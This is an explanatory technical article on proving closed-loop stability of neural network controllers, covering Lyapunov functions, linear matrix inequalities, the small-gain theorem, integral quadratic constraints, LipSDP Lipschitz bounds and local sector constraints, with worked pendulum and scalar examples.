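# Certifying the stability of neural network controllers with small-gain tests and integral quadratic constraints

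## Neural controllers in feedback loops and what a stability certificate states

A neural controller is a neural network that takes measurements of a machine as input and outputs the commands that drive it. Control engineers call the machine, or its mathematical model, the plant. The controller and the plant form a closed loop when each one's output feeds into the other. A stability certificate is a proof that this loop settles at its intended resting point from every starting state in a stated set. In practice, the proof is the output of a numerical optimization. The mathematics comes from robust control, the branch of control theory for plants that engineers know only approximately.

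Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, trained a network to balance an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg on a half-meter rod, using a motor that can apply at most 0.7 newton-meters (Nm) of torque. The state of this plant consists of the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity. The network has two layers of 32 neurons, each of which applies the S-shaped function tanh to a weighted sum of its inputs. Every 0.02 seconds, the network receives the state and outputs a torque, the torque moves the pendulum, and the new state goes back into the network.

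Standing upright at rest is an equilibrium of this loop because the network outputs zero torque there and the pendulum stays still. Yin and colleagues ensured this by training the network without bias terms, since tanh(0) = 0. An equilibrium can still be useless if the slightest disturbance drives the system away from it, as with a pencil balanced on its point. Engineers therefore want asymptotic stability, which Nikolakopoulou, Hong and Braatz (2022) define in two parts in *Dynamic state feedback controller and observer design for dynamic artificial neural network*. First, for any tolerance ε there must be a distance δ such that every trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. Second, trajectories that start close enough must converge to the equilibrium. Convergence alone is not enough because it allows trajectories that start near the equilibrium to move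 far away before returning.

Stability is global if the loop converges to the equilibrium from every starting state. If it is only local, we also need to know the region of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which the loop converges. For this pendulum, the motor's torque limits that region. Gravity's torque peaks at about 0.74 Nm when the rod is horizontal, slightly more than the motor can supply, so a pendulum released at rest 80 degrees from the vertical falls further whatever the network outputs.

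### What simulations leave open

Suppose ten thousand simulated runs all end upright. Each run shows what happens for only one starting state and one plant, and infinitely many states remain untested. A nonlinear loop can contain a second equilibrium or a sustained oscillation that attracts only a small set of starting states, which random sampling may well miss. The runs do give a useful statistical estimate of how often the loop fails under the sampling distribution, but they don't prove that it is stable from every starting state.

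The other gap is that the real plant may differ from the model. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, a set of slides from the early 2000s, Anderson, Young and colleagues show a conventional controller for a simulated distillation column, a chemical separation unit. The controller responded well on the model its designers had tuned it for and terribly when that model was perturbed. No number of further runs on the original model would have revealed this failure.

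### Lyapunov functions and the search for one

Control theorists use Lyapunov functions to prove properties of infinitely many trajectories without computing any of them. A Lyapunov function V is an energy-like function of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step of the loop. For the linear system x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k), V = x² is a Lyapunov function because V(k+1) = 0.25 V(k). V therefore shrinks to zero from any starting state, and so x does too.

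With two state variables the choice needs more care. Consider

x₁(k+1) = 0.5 x₁(k) + x₂(k),  x₂(k+1) = 0.5 x₂(k).

This system is stable, yet from the state (0, 1) it moves to (1, 0.5), and the squared length x₁² + x₂² rises from 1 to 1.25. Squared length is therefore not a Lyapunov function here. The weighted version V = x₁² + 4x₂² is one: on that same step it falls from 4 to 2, and it falls on every other step too. In general one tries V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix of weights. For a linear loop x(k+1) = A x(k), the function V is positive and decreasing exactly when

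P ≻ 0 and AᵀPA − P ≺ 0,

where ≻ 0 means positive definite (xᵀPx > 0 for every nonzero x) and ≺ 0 means negative definite.

Both conditions are linear matrix inequalities, or LMIs. An LMI requires a symmetric matrix F₀ + z₁F₁ + … + z_mF_m to be positive or negative definite. The matrix depends linearly on the unknowns z₁, …, z_m, which here are the entries of P. A semidefinite program, or SDP, optimizes a linear objective subject to LMI constraints.

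These problems are convex: if two matrices P both satisfy the inequalities, so does every weighted average of them. A search therefore can't get stuck in a local optimum, and Nikolakopoulou and colleagues note that efficient algorithms and ready-made software exist for such problems. A solver either finds a P or shows, up to numerical tolerance, that there is none. Every stable linear loop has a quadratic Lyapunov function, so it is enough to search among quadratic functions when the loop is linear, but a stable nonlinear loop may not have one.

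For a loop that is stable only locally, V also defines the certified set. Suppose V decreases at every state in the ellipse xᵀPx ≤ 1 except the equilibrium. A trajectory that starts in the ellipse can't leave, because leaving would require V to increase, so V keeps decreasing and the trajectory converges to the equilibrium. The whole ellipse therefore lies within the region of attraction. Yin and colleagues certify their pendulum this way. They minimize the trace of P (the sum of its diagonal entries), which tends to make the ellipse large, subject to LMIs that guarantee the decrease.

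A second notion of stability concerns only a system's inputs and outputs. *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Jin and Lavaei, 2018) defines the gain of a system with input u and output y as the supremum of ‖y‖₂/‖u‖₂ over all inputs, where ‖u‖₂ is the square root of the input's energy, the integral of u² over time. For example, the system ẏ + y = u, taken from the slides by Anderson and colleagues, has a gain of 1 because slow inputs pass through almost unchanged and fast ones come out smaller. If a closed loop has finite gain, a disturbance of finite energy always produces a response of finite energy. For linear systems, checking the gain also reduces to an LMI through the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma, which replaces a condition at each of infinitely many frequencies with one matrix inequality.

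### Replacing the troublesome part with an inequality

None of this applies directly to a pendulum controlled by a neural network, because that loop is not linear. The methods all handle this by splitting the loop into a linear part, which is known exactly, and a part that is hard to analyze. They describe the hard part only by an inequality that it satisfies, then prove that the loop is stable for anything in its place that satisfies the same inequality.

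The first nonlinearity in the pendulum's equation of motion comes from gravity, whose torque is proportional to sin θ. Yin and colleagues write sin θ as θ − q, where q = θ − sin θ, and put the θ in the linear part. The remainder q is small near the vertical. For angles up to 0.73 radians (about 42 degrees), it lies between 0 and 0.087θ, and the proof uses such bounds in place of the sine. They treat the motor's torque limit and the network similarly. The network's weights are matrix multiplications, so they also go in the linear part. That leaves 64 copies of tanh, each of which stays between two straight lines.

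A scalar example shows how the proof then goes. Let

x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + 0.3 w(k),

where w comes from some unknown function of x about which one knows only that |w| ≤ |x|, or equivalently x² − w² ≥ 0. Try V = x². Its change over one step is (0.5x + 0.3w)² − x², which is not negative for every pair (x, w), since a large enough w makes it positive. But only pairs that obey the inequality can occur. So add a nonnegative multiple of the known inequality, say 0.2(x² − w²):

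(0.5x + 0.3w)² − x² + 0.2(x² − w²) = −0.55x² + 0.3xw − 0.11w².

The right-hand side is negative for every pair other than (0, 0). The added term on the left is never negative for pairs that can occur, so the change in V must be negative. The loop is therefore stable for every function that satisfies the bound. The factor 0.2 is the simplest case of a multiplier. The solver searches for it together with P, and the problem remains an SDP because both enter linearly. With 64 neurons there are 64 such factors, one per activation function, and the algebra is otherwise the same.

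If the coefficient 0.3 is raised to 0.7 and w = −tanh(x), the loop is stable, since x(k+1) always lies between −0.2x(k) and 0.5x(k). But no proof based only on |w| ≤ |x| can succeed, because that inequality also allows w = x, which gives x(k+1) = 1.2x(k), and this diverges. Control theorists use the term conservatism for the extent to which a test fails to certify loops, or starting states, that are in fact stable. Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, traces the conservatism of the classical tests to the same cause, since their conclusions have to hold for all the nonlinearities that share a bound. In this example, the proof succeeds if it also uses the fact that −tanh(x) lies between −x and 0, which excludes w = x. Much of the research on neural controllers consists of finding inequalities that exclude more of the behavior the network cannot produce, without making the SDP too large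 to solve.

A failed search therefore does not show whether the loop is stable. The loop may be unstable, or it may be stable but the inequalities are too loose or the proof needs a Lyapunov function that is not quadratic.

### Where the method comes from

The split is much older than its use on neural networks. LTH's *Nonlinear Control Theory 2017* (2017), a lecture course from Lund, gives 1944 as the year in which Lur'e and Postnikov posed the original problem of determining which linear systems are stable in feedback with every function that lies between two given lines. Checking only the straight lines in between is not enough. Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that it would be, and Kalman proposed a more cautious version in 1957 that restricts the function's slope, but both conjectures are false. Some loops are stable for every straight line in the range and still oscillate forever with some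 curved function in the same range, so the later tests need a proof for the whole class. Popov supplied a sufficient condition for stability in 1960.

Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, did not require any part of the loop to be linear or constant in time. He sought conditions on the separate components that keep the signals in the connected loop bounded. The best-known result, the small-gain theorem, guarantees this when the product of the two components' gains is below one. In 1997 Megretski and Rantzer brought this and many other results into one framework, integral quadratic constraints (IQCs), which are quadratic inequalities on signals over time. The Lund course describes how to use the framework by collecting from a library the constraints that the hard-to-analyze component satisfies, then using convex optimization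 to find a weighted combination that proves stability.

Researchers applied these tools to neural controllers soon afterwards. Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, credits Suykens and De Moor with earlier stability results for networks with fixed weights, and presents stability during learning as his own main advance. In his design the network adds a correction to the existing controller's output. He treats the tanh units as one uncertainty and the changing weights as another, and computes how far the weights can move from their current values before the stability proof fails. These limits form a box in the space of weights. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights by trial and error to reduce tracking error, and can move them freely within the box. When they reach its edge, the program computes a new box.

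Kretchmar, Young and colleagues (2001), in *Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability*, tested the scheme on two control tasks. The loop became unstable for a period partway through training without the boxes, but not with them. Anderson, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the approach to networks with internal memory.

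A parallel line of work in chemical engineering used the neural network as a model of the plant. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues credit Ríos-Patrón and Braatz (1998) with observing that such a network is a linear system in feedback with a stack of bounded scalar functions. This is Lur'e's problem with many scalar functions instead of one. In 2018, Kim, Ríos-Patrón and Braatz used the same form to derive stability tests from the bounds and slopes of the activation functions.

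Interest in neural controllers returned as deep reinforcement learning began to produce capable ones, and work on certifying their stability followed. Jin and Lavaei bounded the network's partial derivatives, which measure how strongly each output reacts to each input, and used a semidefinite program to find bounds under which the loop keeps a finite gain. They tested this on formation flight and on frequency regulation in a power grid. Their theorem requires the plant's linear part to be stable without the network, so it covers an inverted pendulum only if another controller already stabilizes it. Two years later, Yin and colleagues bounded each activation function separately and did not need that assumption.

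*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) applies the same template to networks whose neuron outputs are found by solving an equation instead of computing one layer after another. It again uses a quadratic V and one multiplier per activation function. Its inequality also gives a decay rate, because it ensures that V shrinks by at least a fixed factor ρ² at each step.

### What a certificate does not cover

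The proof applies to the model of the plant. Yin and colleagues' LMIs contain the pendulum's mass, length and friction as numbers, so the certificate guarantees nothing about a pendulum with a heavier bob. One can extend the claim to a family of plants by also describing the modeling error with an inequality, but showing that the real machine belongs to that family requires measurements, which solving an SDP cannot replace.

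The proof also covers only starting states inside the certified set. If the pendulum starts outside this ellipse, it may recover or fall. This matters most when an unforeseen disturbance, such as a shove, pushes the state out of the ellipse after the loop has been running well inside it.

Finally, a stable controller may still perform badly. If a plant is stable without control, a controller that always outputs zero can be certified even though it does nothing. Kretchmar describes the usual conflict, in which more aggressive control tends to perform better but bring the loop closer to instability. For the distillation column, the slides by Anderson and colleagues report a summed squared tracking error on the perturbed plant of 0.646 for the controller designed without regard to model error and 0.286 for the robust one. Adding a network that learned inside the certified boxes reduced the error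 to 0.243. In those experiments the stability proof made learning safe, but the improvement in tracking had to be measured afterwards. More recent work certifies performance as well. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains the controller together with a certificate of robust dissipativity, which bounds how fast stored energy in the loop can grow, given what flows in and out, for all the plants in a stated family. A limit on the gain from disturbances to errors is one such bound.

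## The small-gain test: treating the network as one bounded gain

The simplest way to replace a neural controller with an inequality is to describe it by a single number, its gain. By Zames's small-gain theorem, the closed loop has finite gain if the gains of the controller and the plant are both finite and their product is below one.

To see why, write g for the plant's gain and h for the controller's, and add a disturbance e to the controller's output. The plant's input u is then the sum of e and the controller's response to the plant's output x, so

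‖u‖ ≤ h‖x‖ + ‖e‖ ≤ gh‖u‖ + ‖e‖, and hence ‖u‖ ≤ ‖e‖ / (1 − gh).

A disturbance of size 1 returns with size at most gh after one trip around the loop, at most (gh)² after two, and so on. Together with the original disturbance, these add up to at most 1/(1 − gh), which is 5 when gh = 0.8. When gh is 1 or more, the sum of these bounds is infinite, and the theorem can't determine whether the loop is stable.

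The rearrangement assumes that ‖u‖ is finite, which is what the theorem must prove. The full proof therefore truncates every signal at a time T, so that its energy is finite, and shows that the resulting bound is the same for every T. The result also covers nonzero starting states, since one can treat such a state as the effect of a single earlier disturbance. In discrete time, a signal whose squares have a finite sum must tend to zero, so if x is the full state of the plant, the loop converges to its equilibrium.

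### A loop that the test mostly misses

In one example, the plant is x⁺ = 0.5x + u, where x⁺ is the next state, and the controller is u = −k tanh(x). The plant's gain is 2, because ‖x‖ ≤ 0.5‖x‖ + ‖u‖ gives ‖x‖ ≤ 2‖u‖, and a long constant input gets arbitrarily close to this bound. The controller's gain is k, since |tanh(x)| ≤ |x|. The test therefore certifies the loop for k below 0.5.

The loop is actually stable for k up to 1.5, so the test certifies only a third of the stable range. The ratio x⁺/x equals 0.5 − k tanh(x)/x, which lies between 0.5 − k and 0.5, so the state shrinks at every step. Above 1.5, a small state flips its sign at each step and grows.

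The bound again leaves out the sign of the controller. The controller u = +k tanh(x) has the same gain, and it does make the equilibrium unstable as soon as k exceeds 0.5.

Engineers recover the sign by loop shifting. They subtract a linear gain from the controller and add it to the plant, which leaves the closed loop unchanged. Here k tanh(x) always lies between 0 and kx, so the natural gain to move is the midpoint, k/2. Write u = −(k/2)x + v, where v = (k/2)x − k tanh(x). The loop becomes

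x⁺ = (0.5 − k/2)x + v, with |v| ≤ (k/2)|x|.

The gain of the new plant is 1/(1 − |0.5 − k/2|), and the gain from x to v is k/2. Their product is below one exactly when k < 1.5, so the test now certifies every k below the true limit. For k = 1.2, for example, the product falls from 2.4 to about 0.67. Shifting adds almost no work, though it won't always recover the exact limit in loops with more states.

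The plant also has to be stable without the network. For x⁺ = 1.2x + u, a single pulse of input makes x grow forever, so the gain is infinite and no controller can bring the product below one. An engineer must first stabilize such a plant, for instance with u = −0.7x + v, and have the network supply only v. Moving the midpoint gain of −k tanh(x) does not help here, because that controller's output never exceeds k in size and the state therefore grows from any x above 5k. No proof can cover all starting states of this loop, although one restricted to a region around the equilibrium may still succeed.

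### From the weights to a gain

For a network f with f(0) = 0, the Lipschitz constant L is an upper bound on the gain, because ‖f(x)‖ = ‖f(x) − f(0)‖ ≤ L‖x‖. It may be larger than the gain, since it also depends on how steep f is far from the equilibrium. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* that computing L exactly is NP-hard, so in practice one computes an upper bound. Any overestimate lowers the largest plant gain that the test accepts. For example, a bound that is twice the true value of L halves it.

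The bound that takes the least computation is the product of the layers' norms. The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and tanh and ReLU (the larger of zero and the input) never increase the difference between two inputs, so this product bounds L. The bound is loose because it assumes that every layer stretches its input by the maximum, while the vector that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an extreme example with two ReLU neurons in sequence, ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)). The product of the norms is a million, but the output is zero for every x. They also cite reports of overestimates by factors ranging from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

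Part of this looseness comes only from how the network's weights are scaled. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged but alters the product of norms. For a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues reduced the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds by searching for good scales. A semidefinite programming method reached 17.88 in almost five minutes, so rescaling alone achieved more than half of that method's reduction.

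### LipSDP, derived for one hidden layer

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced the semidefinite approach, which they named LipSDP, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Unlike the product of norms, LipSDP uses the fact that activation functions such as tanh and ReLU never decrease.

Take a network f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, where φ applies the activation function to each neuron, and two inputs that differ by a vector a. The biases cancel, so the neurons' inputs differ by v = W₀a. Let p be the vector of differences between the neurons' outputs. Every chord of tanh or ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so pᵢ lies between 0 and vᵢ, or equivalently pᵢ(vᵢ − pᵢ) ≥ 0. The outputs of the network differ by W₁p. To prove that L is a Lipschitz bound, it is enough to find multipliers tᵢ ≥ 0 such that

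‖W₁p‖² − L²‖a‖² + 2 Σ tᵢpᵢ(vᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ 0 for all vectors a and p,

because the sum is never negative for differences that can actually occur. The left side is a quadratic form in a and p. With T as the diagonal matrix of the multipliers and a semicolon between the two rows of blocks, the condition becomes the LMI

[ −L²I, W₀ᵀT ; TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T ] ≼ 0,

where ≼ 0 means that the quadratic form is never positive. The matrix is linear in L² and T, so an SDP can minimize L². Deeper networks lead to a larger matrix of the same kind, again with one multiplier per neuron. Loop shifting fits in as well: to bound what remains after moving a linear gain K from the network to the plant, one replaces W₁p with W₁p − Ka.

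A network with two neurons is small enough to do by hand. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, use one that approximates the cosine between −π/2 and π/2, which one can write as

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

Each layer has norm √2, so the product is 2. Both neurons' inputs differ by the same number a, and for t₁ = t₂ = 1 the LipSDP argument comes down to the identity

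a² − (p₁ − p₂)² = 2p₁(a − p₁) + 2p₂(a − p₂) + (a − p₁ − p₂)².

No term on the right can be negative, so |p₁ − p₂| ≤ |a|, which makes 1 a Lipschitz bound. The true constant is about 0.93. The product of norms is 2 because it allows one neuron's output to rise while the other's falls, which cannot happen when both inputs rise.

LipSDP can also overestimate the Lipschitz constant, because the biases do not appear in its LMI. If both neurons had the bias +1, the two tanh terms would cancel and f would be constant, but LipSDP would still return 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that for ReLU and tanh networks, ignoring the biases can inflate the bound by a factor proportional to the width of a layer, and that the errors of successive layers multiply. They also found that the plain product can be good enough if the network is trained to keep it small. Their networks used sine and cosine activations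 and a limit on the product. At most of the limits tested, they reached a lower classification cross-entropy than networks whose layers have a built-in Lipschitz bound.

### The faulty multipliers

Fazlyab and colleagues offered three versions of LipSDP: one multiplier per layer, one per neuron, and additional multipliers for every pair of neurons. They presented the third as the most accurate, but Pauli and colleagues showed that it is wrong because it can return a number below the true Lipschitz constant.

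The additional multipliers rest on the claim that for any two neurons i and j

(pᵢ − pⱼ)((vᵢ − vⱼ) − (pᵢ − pⱼ)) ≥ 0.

In the cosine network v₁ = v₂, so the claim reduces to −(p₁ − p₂)² ≥ 0. This holds only if p₁ = p₂, which would make the output constant. The faulty version therefore certifies any positive Lipschitz bound for a function whose slope reaches 0.93. A stability test that used such a bound could certify an unstable loop.

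The mistake in the original proof is to treat two shifted copies of the activation function as the same function. Because p₁ and p₂ are changes from two different starting points, they lie on different curves, here tanh(1 + a) − tanh(1) and tanh(−1 + a) − tanh(−1). The slope restriction applies to two neurons that share an activation function when their inputs and outputs are compared directly, since both points then lie on the same curve. It does not bound the slope of a line from one shifted copy to the other.

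The versions with one multiplier per neuron or per layer remain valid, as does the derivation above. Later papers, including *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), state the theorem with a diagonal T. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) uses diagonal multipliers for slope-restricted activations in control problems. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the least conservative bounds of any method with a polynomial-time guarantee but becomes very slow for large networks. Xue and colleagues are among those who have sped it up.

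Correct inequalities that couple neurons do exist. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, characterized every quadratic inequality that the differences in a layer of ReLU neurons satisfy. For a small network with three hidden neurons, diagonal multipliers gave a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528 and the complete set gave 1.1817. The largest ratio of output change to input change among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the second bound is essentially exact. But the complete set involves 4ⁿ matrix conditions for n neurons, so it is practical only for very small networks.

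### Inequalities for a whole network over a region

A Lipschitz bound is one kind of quadratic inequality between changes in a network's input and changes in its output. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) generalizes LipSDP to certify any such inequality over a chosen region of inputs. The method first computes an interval for each neuron's input, layer by layer, and then the range of slopes the activation function has on that interval. If the input to a tanh neuron stays within ±0.5, for example, the slope is at least 0.78 rather than just positive. A ReLU neuron whose input never changes sign is linear. Biases now matter because they shift the intervals.

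On a classifier of handwritten digits, the resulting local Lipschitz bound was 6.75, compared with 14.38 for the global one. This roughly doubled the perturbation per pixel that provably leaves the classification unchanged, from 0.028 to 0.059.

For control, the more important advantage is being able to choose which inequality to prove. With a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bf(x) and V(x) = xᵀPx, the change V(x⁺) − V(x) is quadratic in x and f(x), and linear in P. A solver can therefore search jointly for P and the multipliers that prove V(x⁺) ≤ V(x). Because this doesn't reduce the network to a single gain, the plant no longer has to be stable on its own.

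Hashemi and colleagues tried this on an unstable plant with two states. They trained a ReLU network with two layers of 32 neurons to imitate model predictive control, which solves an optimization problem at every step to choose the input. The largest square on which the test succeeded was |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 0.669, and they certified an ellipse inside it that no trajectory leaves. This proves that the state stays bounded, but proving convergence would require V to decrease strictly. The region is fairly small. The plant's second state obeys x₂⁺ = 1.2x₂ + 0.5u with |u| ≤ 1, so the input limit by itself rules out recovery only when |x₂| exceeds 2.5.

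### A separate bound for each partial derivative

Like the small-gain test, Jin and Lavaei describe the controller only by bounds on its input-output behavior, but they use many bounds instead of one. They show why with the function (tanh(0.5x₁) − ax₁, sin x₂), where a is an unknown number between −0.1 and 0.1. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, which does not capture that the first output depends only on x₁, with slopes between −0.1 and 0.6, and the second only on x₂. Such structure is common in decentralized control, where each controller receives only some of the measurements.

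They therefore assume a lower and an upper bound on each partial derivative ∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ, where πᵢ is output i of the controller and xⱼ is measurement j. Moving from the equilibrium at zero to x one coordinate at a time splits each output into a sum of contributions, πᵢ(x) = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ, in which qᵢⱼ is xⱼ times some number between the two bounds. If cᵢⱼ is the midpoint of the bounds and rᵢⱼ half the distance between them, then

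rᵢⱼ²xⱼ² − (qᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼxⱼ)² ≥ 0.

This applies loop shifting separately to each measurement-output pair. If a controller does not receive a measurement, both bounds and the contribution are zero.

For a linear plant that is stable on its own, the SDP looks for a matrix P, multipliers λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and a number γ such that V = xᵀPx satisfies

dV/dt + Σ λᵢⱼ(rᵢⱼ²xⱼ² − (qᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼxⱼ)²) < γ|e|² − |x|²/γ.

Here e is the random exploration that reinforcement learning adds to the controller's output. The sum is never negative, so dropping it and integrating over time from x = 0 shows that the energy of x is at most γ² times the energy of e. For fixed γ and fixed derivative bounds, the condition is an LMI, so Jin and Lavaei start with a small γ and raise it until the solver succeeds, then repeat this for other bounds. An additional IQC covers a nonlinear part of the plant. The SDP does not contain the network's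 weights, so its size does not depend on the size of the network. The certificate also stays valid while the weights change during learning, as long as the derivatives stay within their bounds.

To keep them there, the training program computes the network's Lipschitz constant l after an update. If l exceeds the certified limit l*, the program multiplies the weights of each of the N layers by (l*/l)^(1/N). When l is the product of the layer norms, this reduces l to exactly l*. Jin and Lavaei also penalize abrupt changes between successive control outputs, which made exploration more effective.

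In their 2018 simulations of formation flight, there are four aircraft, and each controller observes only the distances to its neighbors. The power-grid task uses a standard model of the New England grid, whose generators have to restore the frequency after a disturbance. The more structure the test used, the larger the Lipschitz constants it could certify:

| Information in the test | Flight formation | Power grid |
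|---|---|---|
| One Lipschitz constant for the whole controller | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which measurements each controller receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also the prevailing sign of each partial derivative | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Replacing the existing controllers with learned ones reduced the cost from 58.3 to 41.0 in the aircraft formation task, where it combines squared errors and control effort, and from 50.8 to 23.9 in the grid task. On the grid, learning without a limit on the Lipschitz constant did slightly better at first, but its performance began to deteriorate after about 500 iterations, and it eventually destabilized the system. Learning with the limit maintained its improvement.

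The figures in the last row of the table are less well supported than the others. Jin and Lavaei obtained the signs by monitoring the derivatives during learning, but the theorem needs the bounds to hold at every state in the region, including states that the simulation never visited. The certificates also assume that the aircraft's roll angles stay within 90 degrees and the grid's phase differences within 60 degrees, because the bounds on the plants' sine terms hold only there. The energy bound alone does not guarantee that the angles stay within these limits.

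### Exact for a larger set of controllers

Most stability tests of this kind are only sufficient, but Jin and Lavaei also prove a converse for linear plants. It concerns a surrogate loop in which each contribution qᵢⱼ may be any response to the state whose ratio to xⱼ stays between the two bounds, even if it doesn't come from a function with bounded derivatives. If the surrogate loop is stable for all such responses, the SDP has a solution.

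The proof considers the expressions rᵢⱼ²‖xⱼ‖² − ‖qᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼxⱼ‖², now with energies over all time, for every input signal q to the plant. If some nonzero q made all of them nonnegative, one could construct an admissible response that sustains q without any outside input, and the loop would not be stable. So if the loop is stable, the set of attainable values stays away from the region where all of them are nonnegative. The set of attainable values has a convex closure, because the plant behaves the same at all times and one can therefore average two signals by delaying the second until the two no longer overlap. The nonnegative region is also convex, so a hyperplane separates the two. Its coefficients are the multipliers λᵢⱼ, and the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma turns the separation into the LMI.

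So using a quadratic V and constant multipliers loses nothing for the surrogate loop. For a linear plant, all remaining conservatism comes from replacing the real controllers with the larger set, and it can be substantial. With one measurement and derivative bounds of 0 and 1, the larger set contains a response that equals x for x between 1 and 2 and zero elsewhere. This response jumps at both ends, which no function with bounded slope can do. The set also contains gains that switch between 0 and 1 over time, and well-timed switching can add energy to an oscillating plant that is stable under each fixed gain. Some protection against such switching may be useful during learning, when the weights keep changing. A trained network with fixed weights can neither jump nor switch, but the test will still reject its loop if one of these other responses would destabilize the plant.

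## Bounding every activation function: sector constraints and local stability

Leaving the network's weights out of the test, as Jin and Lavaei do, discards most of what an engineer knows about a trained controller. The first theorem of Yin and colleagues keeps every weight exactly as it is and uses inequalities only for the activation functions. It applies to a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu with known matrices A and B, and it certifies an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop converges. (The pendulum, with its sine term and torque limit, needs an extension for uncertain plants.)

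LipSDP also replaces activation functions with quadratic constraints, but it analyzes a network outside any feedback loop. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) used the same idea in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* to compute an ellipsoid that contains a network's output with a given probability when the input is random. In a feedback loop, the network's output changes its next input, so the constraints have to hold at every time step.

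### Separating the weights from the activation functions

Take a network with two hidden layers and no biases. Let v₁ and v₂ be the vectors of inputs to the activation functions in the two layers, and w₁ and w₂ the vectors of their outputs:

v₁ = W₀x,  w₁ = φ(v₁),  v₂ = W₁w₁,  w₂ = φ(v₂),  u = W₂w₂.

Stacking the layers into v = (v₁, v₂) and w = (w₁, w₂) turns this into

u = Kw,  v = Gx + Hw,  w = φ(v),

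where K = [0, W₂], G = [W₀ ; 0] and H = [0, 0 ; W₁, 0].

The equations for u and v are linear and contain all the weights. The remaining equation, w = φ(v), applies a separate scalar function at each neuron. The description is exact so far, and more layers only add blocks to the three matrices.

Each layer receives only the outputs of earlier layers, so the nonzero blocks of H lie below the diagonal and one can compute v and w layer by layer. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* allows any H, so one must first prove that the equations have exactly one solution for each x. For tanh and ReLU, this holds if the absolute values of the entries in every row of H sum to less than one.

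### Why the global sector fails on an unstable plant

A scalar function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph lies between the lines αv and βv, or equivalently if

(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0.

The sector is global if this holds for every v. Both tanh and ReLU lie in the global sector [0, 1].

Consider the loop

x⁺ = 1.2x + u,  u = −0.8 tanh(x).

The plant is unstable without control. The controller is a one-neuron network with v = x, w = tanh(v) and u = −0.8w. Near zero, tanh(x) is close to x, so the state is multiplied by about 0.4 at each step.

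The global sector constrains w only to lie between 0 and x. This allows w = 0, which means no control, and then x⁺ = 1.2x grows forever. Therefore no Lyapunov function can prove stability using this sector alone.

The same obstacle arises for every network of the form above. If all the inequalities allow w = 0, they also allow u = 0, so the test can succeed only if the plant is stable on its own, as in the small-gain test. La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, prove a general version of this result for loops in which a recurrent network models the plant. Their global test can succeed only if the same quadratic Lyapunov function also proves the loop stable with every activation output set to zero.

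Any certificate for this loop also has to be local, because an input of at most 0.8 cannot bring the state back from x = 4 or beyond.

### Local sectors and how to find them

If v stays between −v̄ and v̄, then tanh(v) lies on or above the line of slope tanh(v̄)/v̄ for positive v, and on or below it for negative v. It therefore satisfies the local sector [tanh(v̄)/v̄, 1]. For v̄ = 0.5 this is [0.92, 1], which is close to a single line, and for v̄ = 3 it is [0.33, 1]. In both sectors, the output is zero only when the input is zero. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) is one recent paper that still uses local sectors for this reason. Its controller acts at irregular times.

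Local sectors require an interval for every neuron's input. Yin and colleagues first assume a box for the first layer, |v₁ᵢ| ≤ v̄ᵢ for each neuron i. They then compute intervals for the later layers with interval bound propagation, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues developed for training image classifiers (*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, 2018). Since tanh is increasing, the interval for a neuron's output runs from tanh of the lower input bound to tanh of the upper one. If these output intervals have midpoints c and half-widths r, the inputs of the next layer have midpoints W₁c, plus any biases, and half-widths |W₁|r, where |W₁| contains the absolute values of the weights. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

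For example, suppose two first-layer neurons have inputs within ±0.5, so their outputs lie within ±0.462. A second-layer neuron multiplies these outputs by 1.5 and −1 and adds them. Its input then lies within ±2.5 × 0.462 = ±1.155, and its local sector is [0.71, 1].

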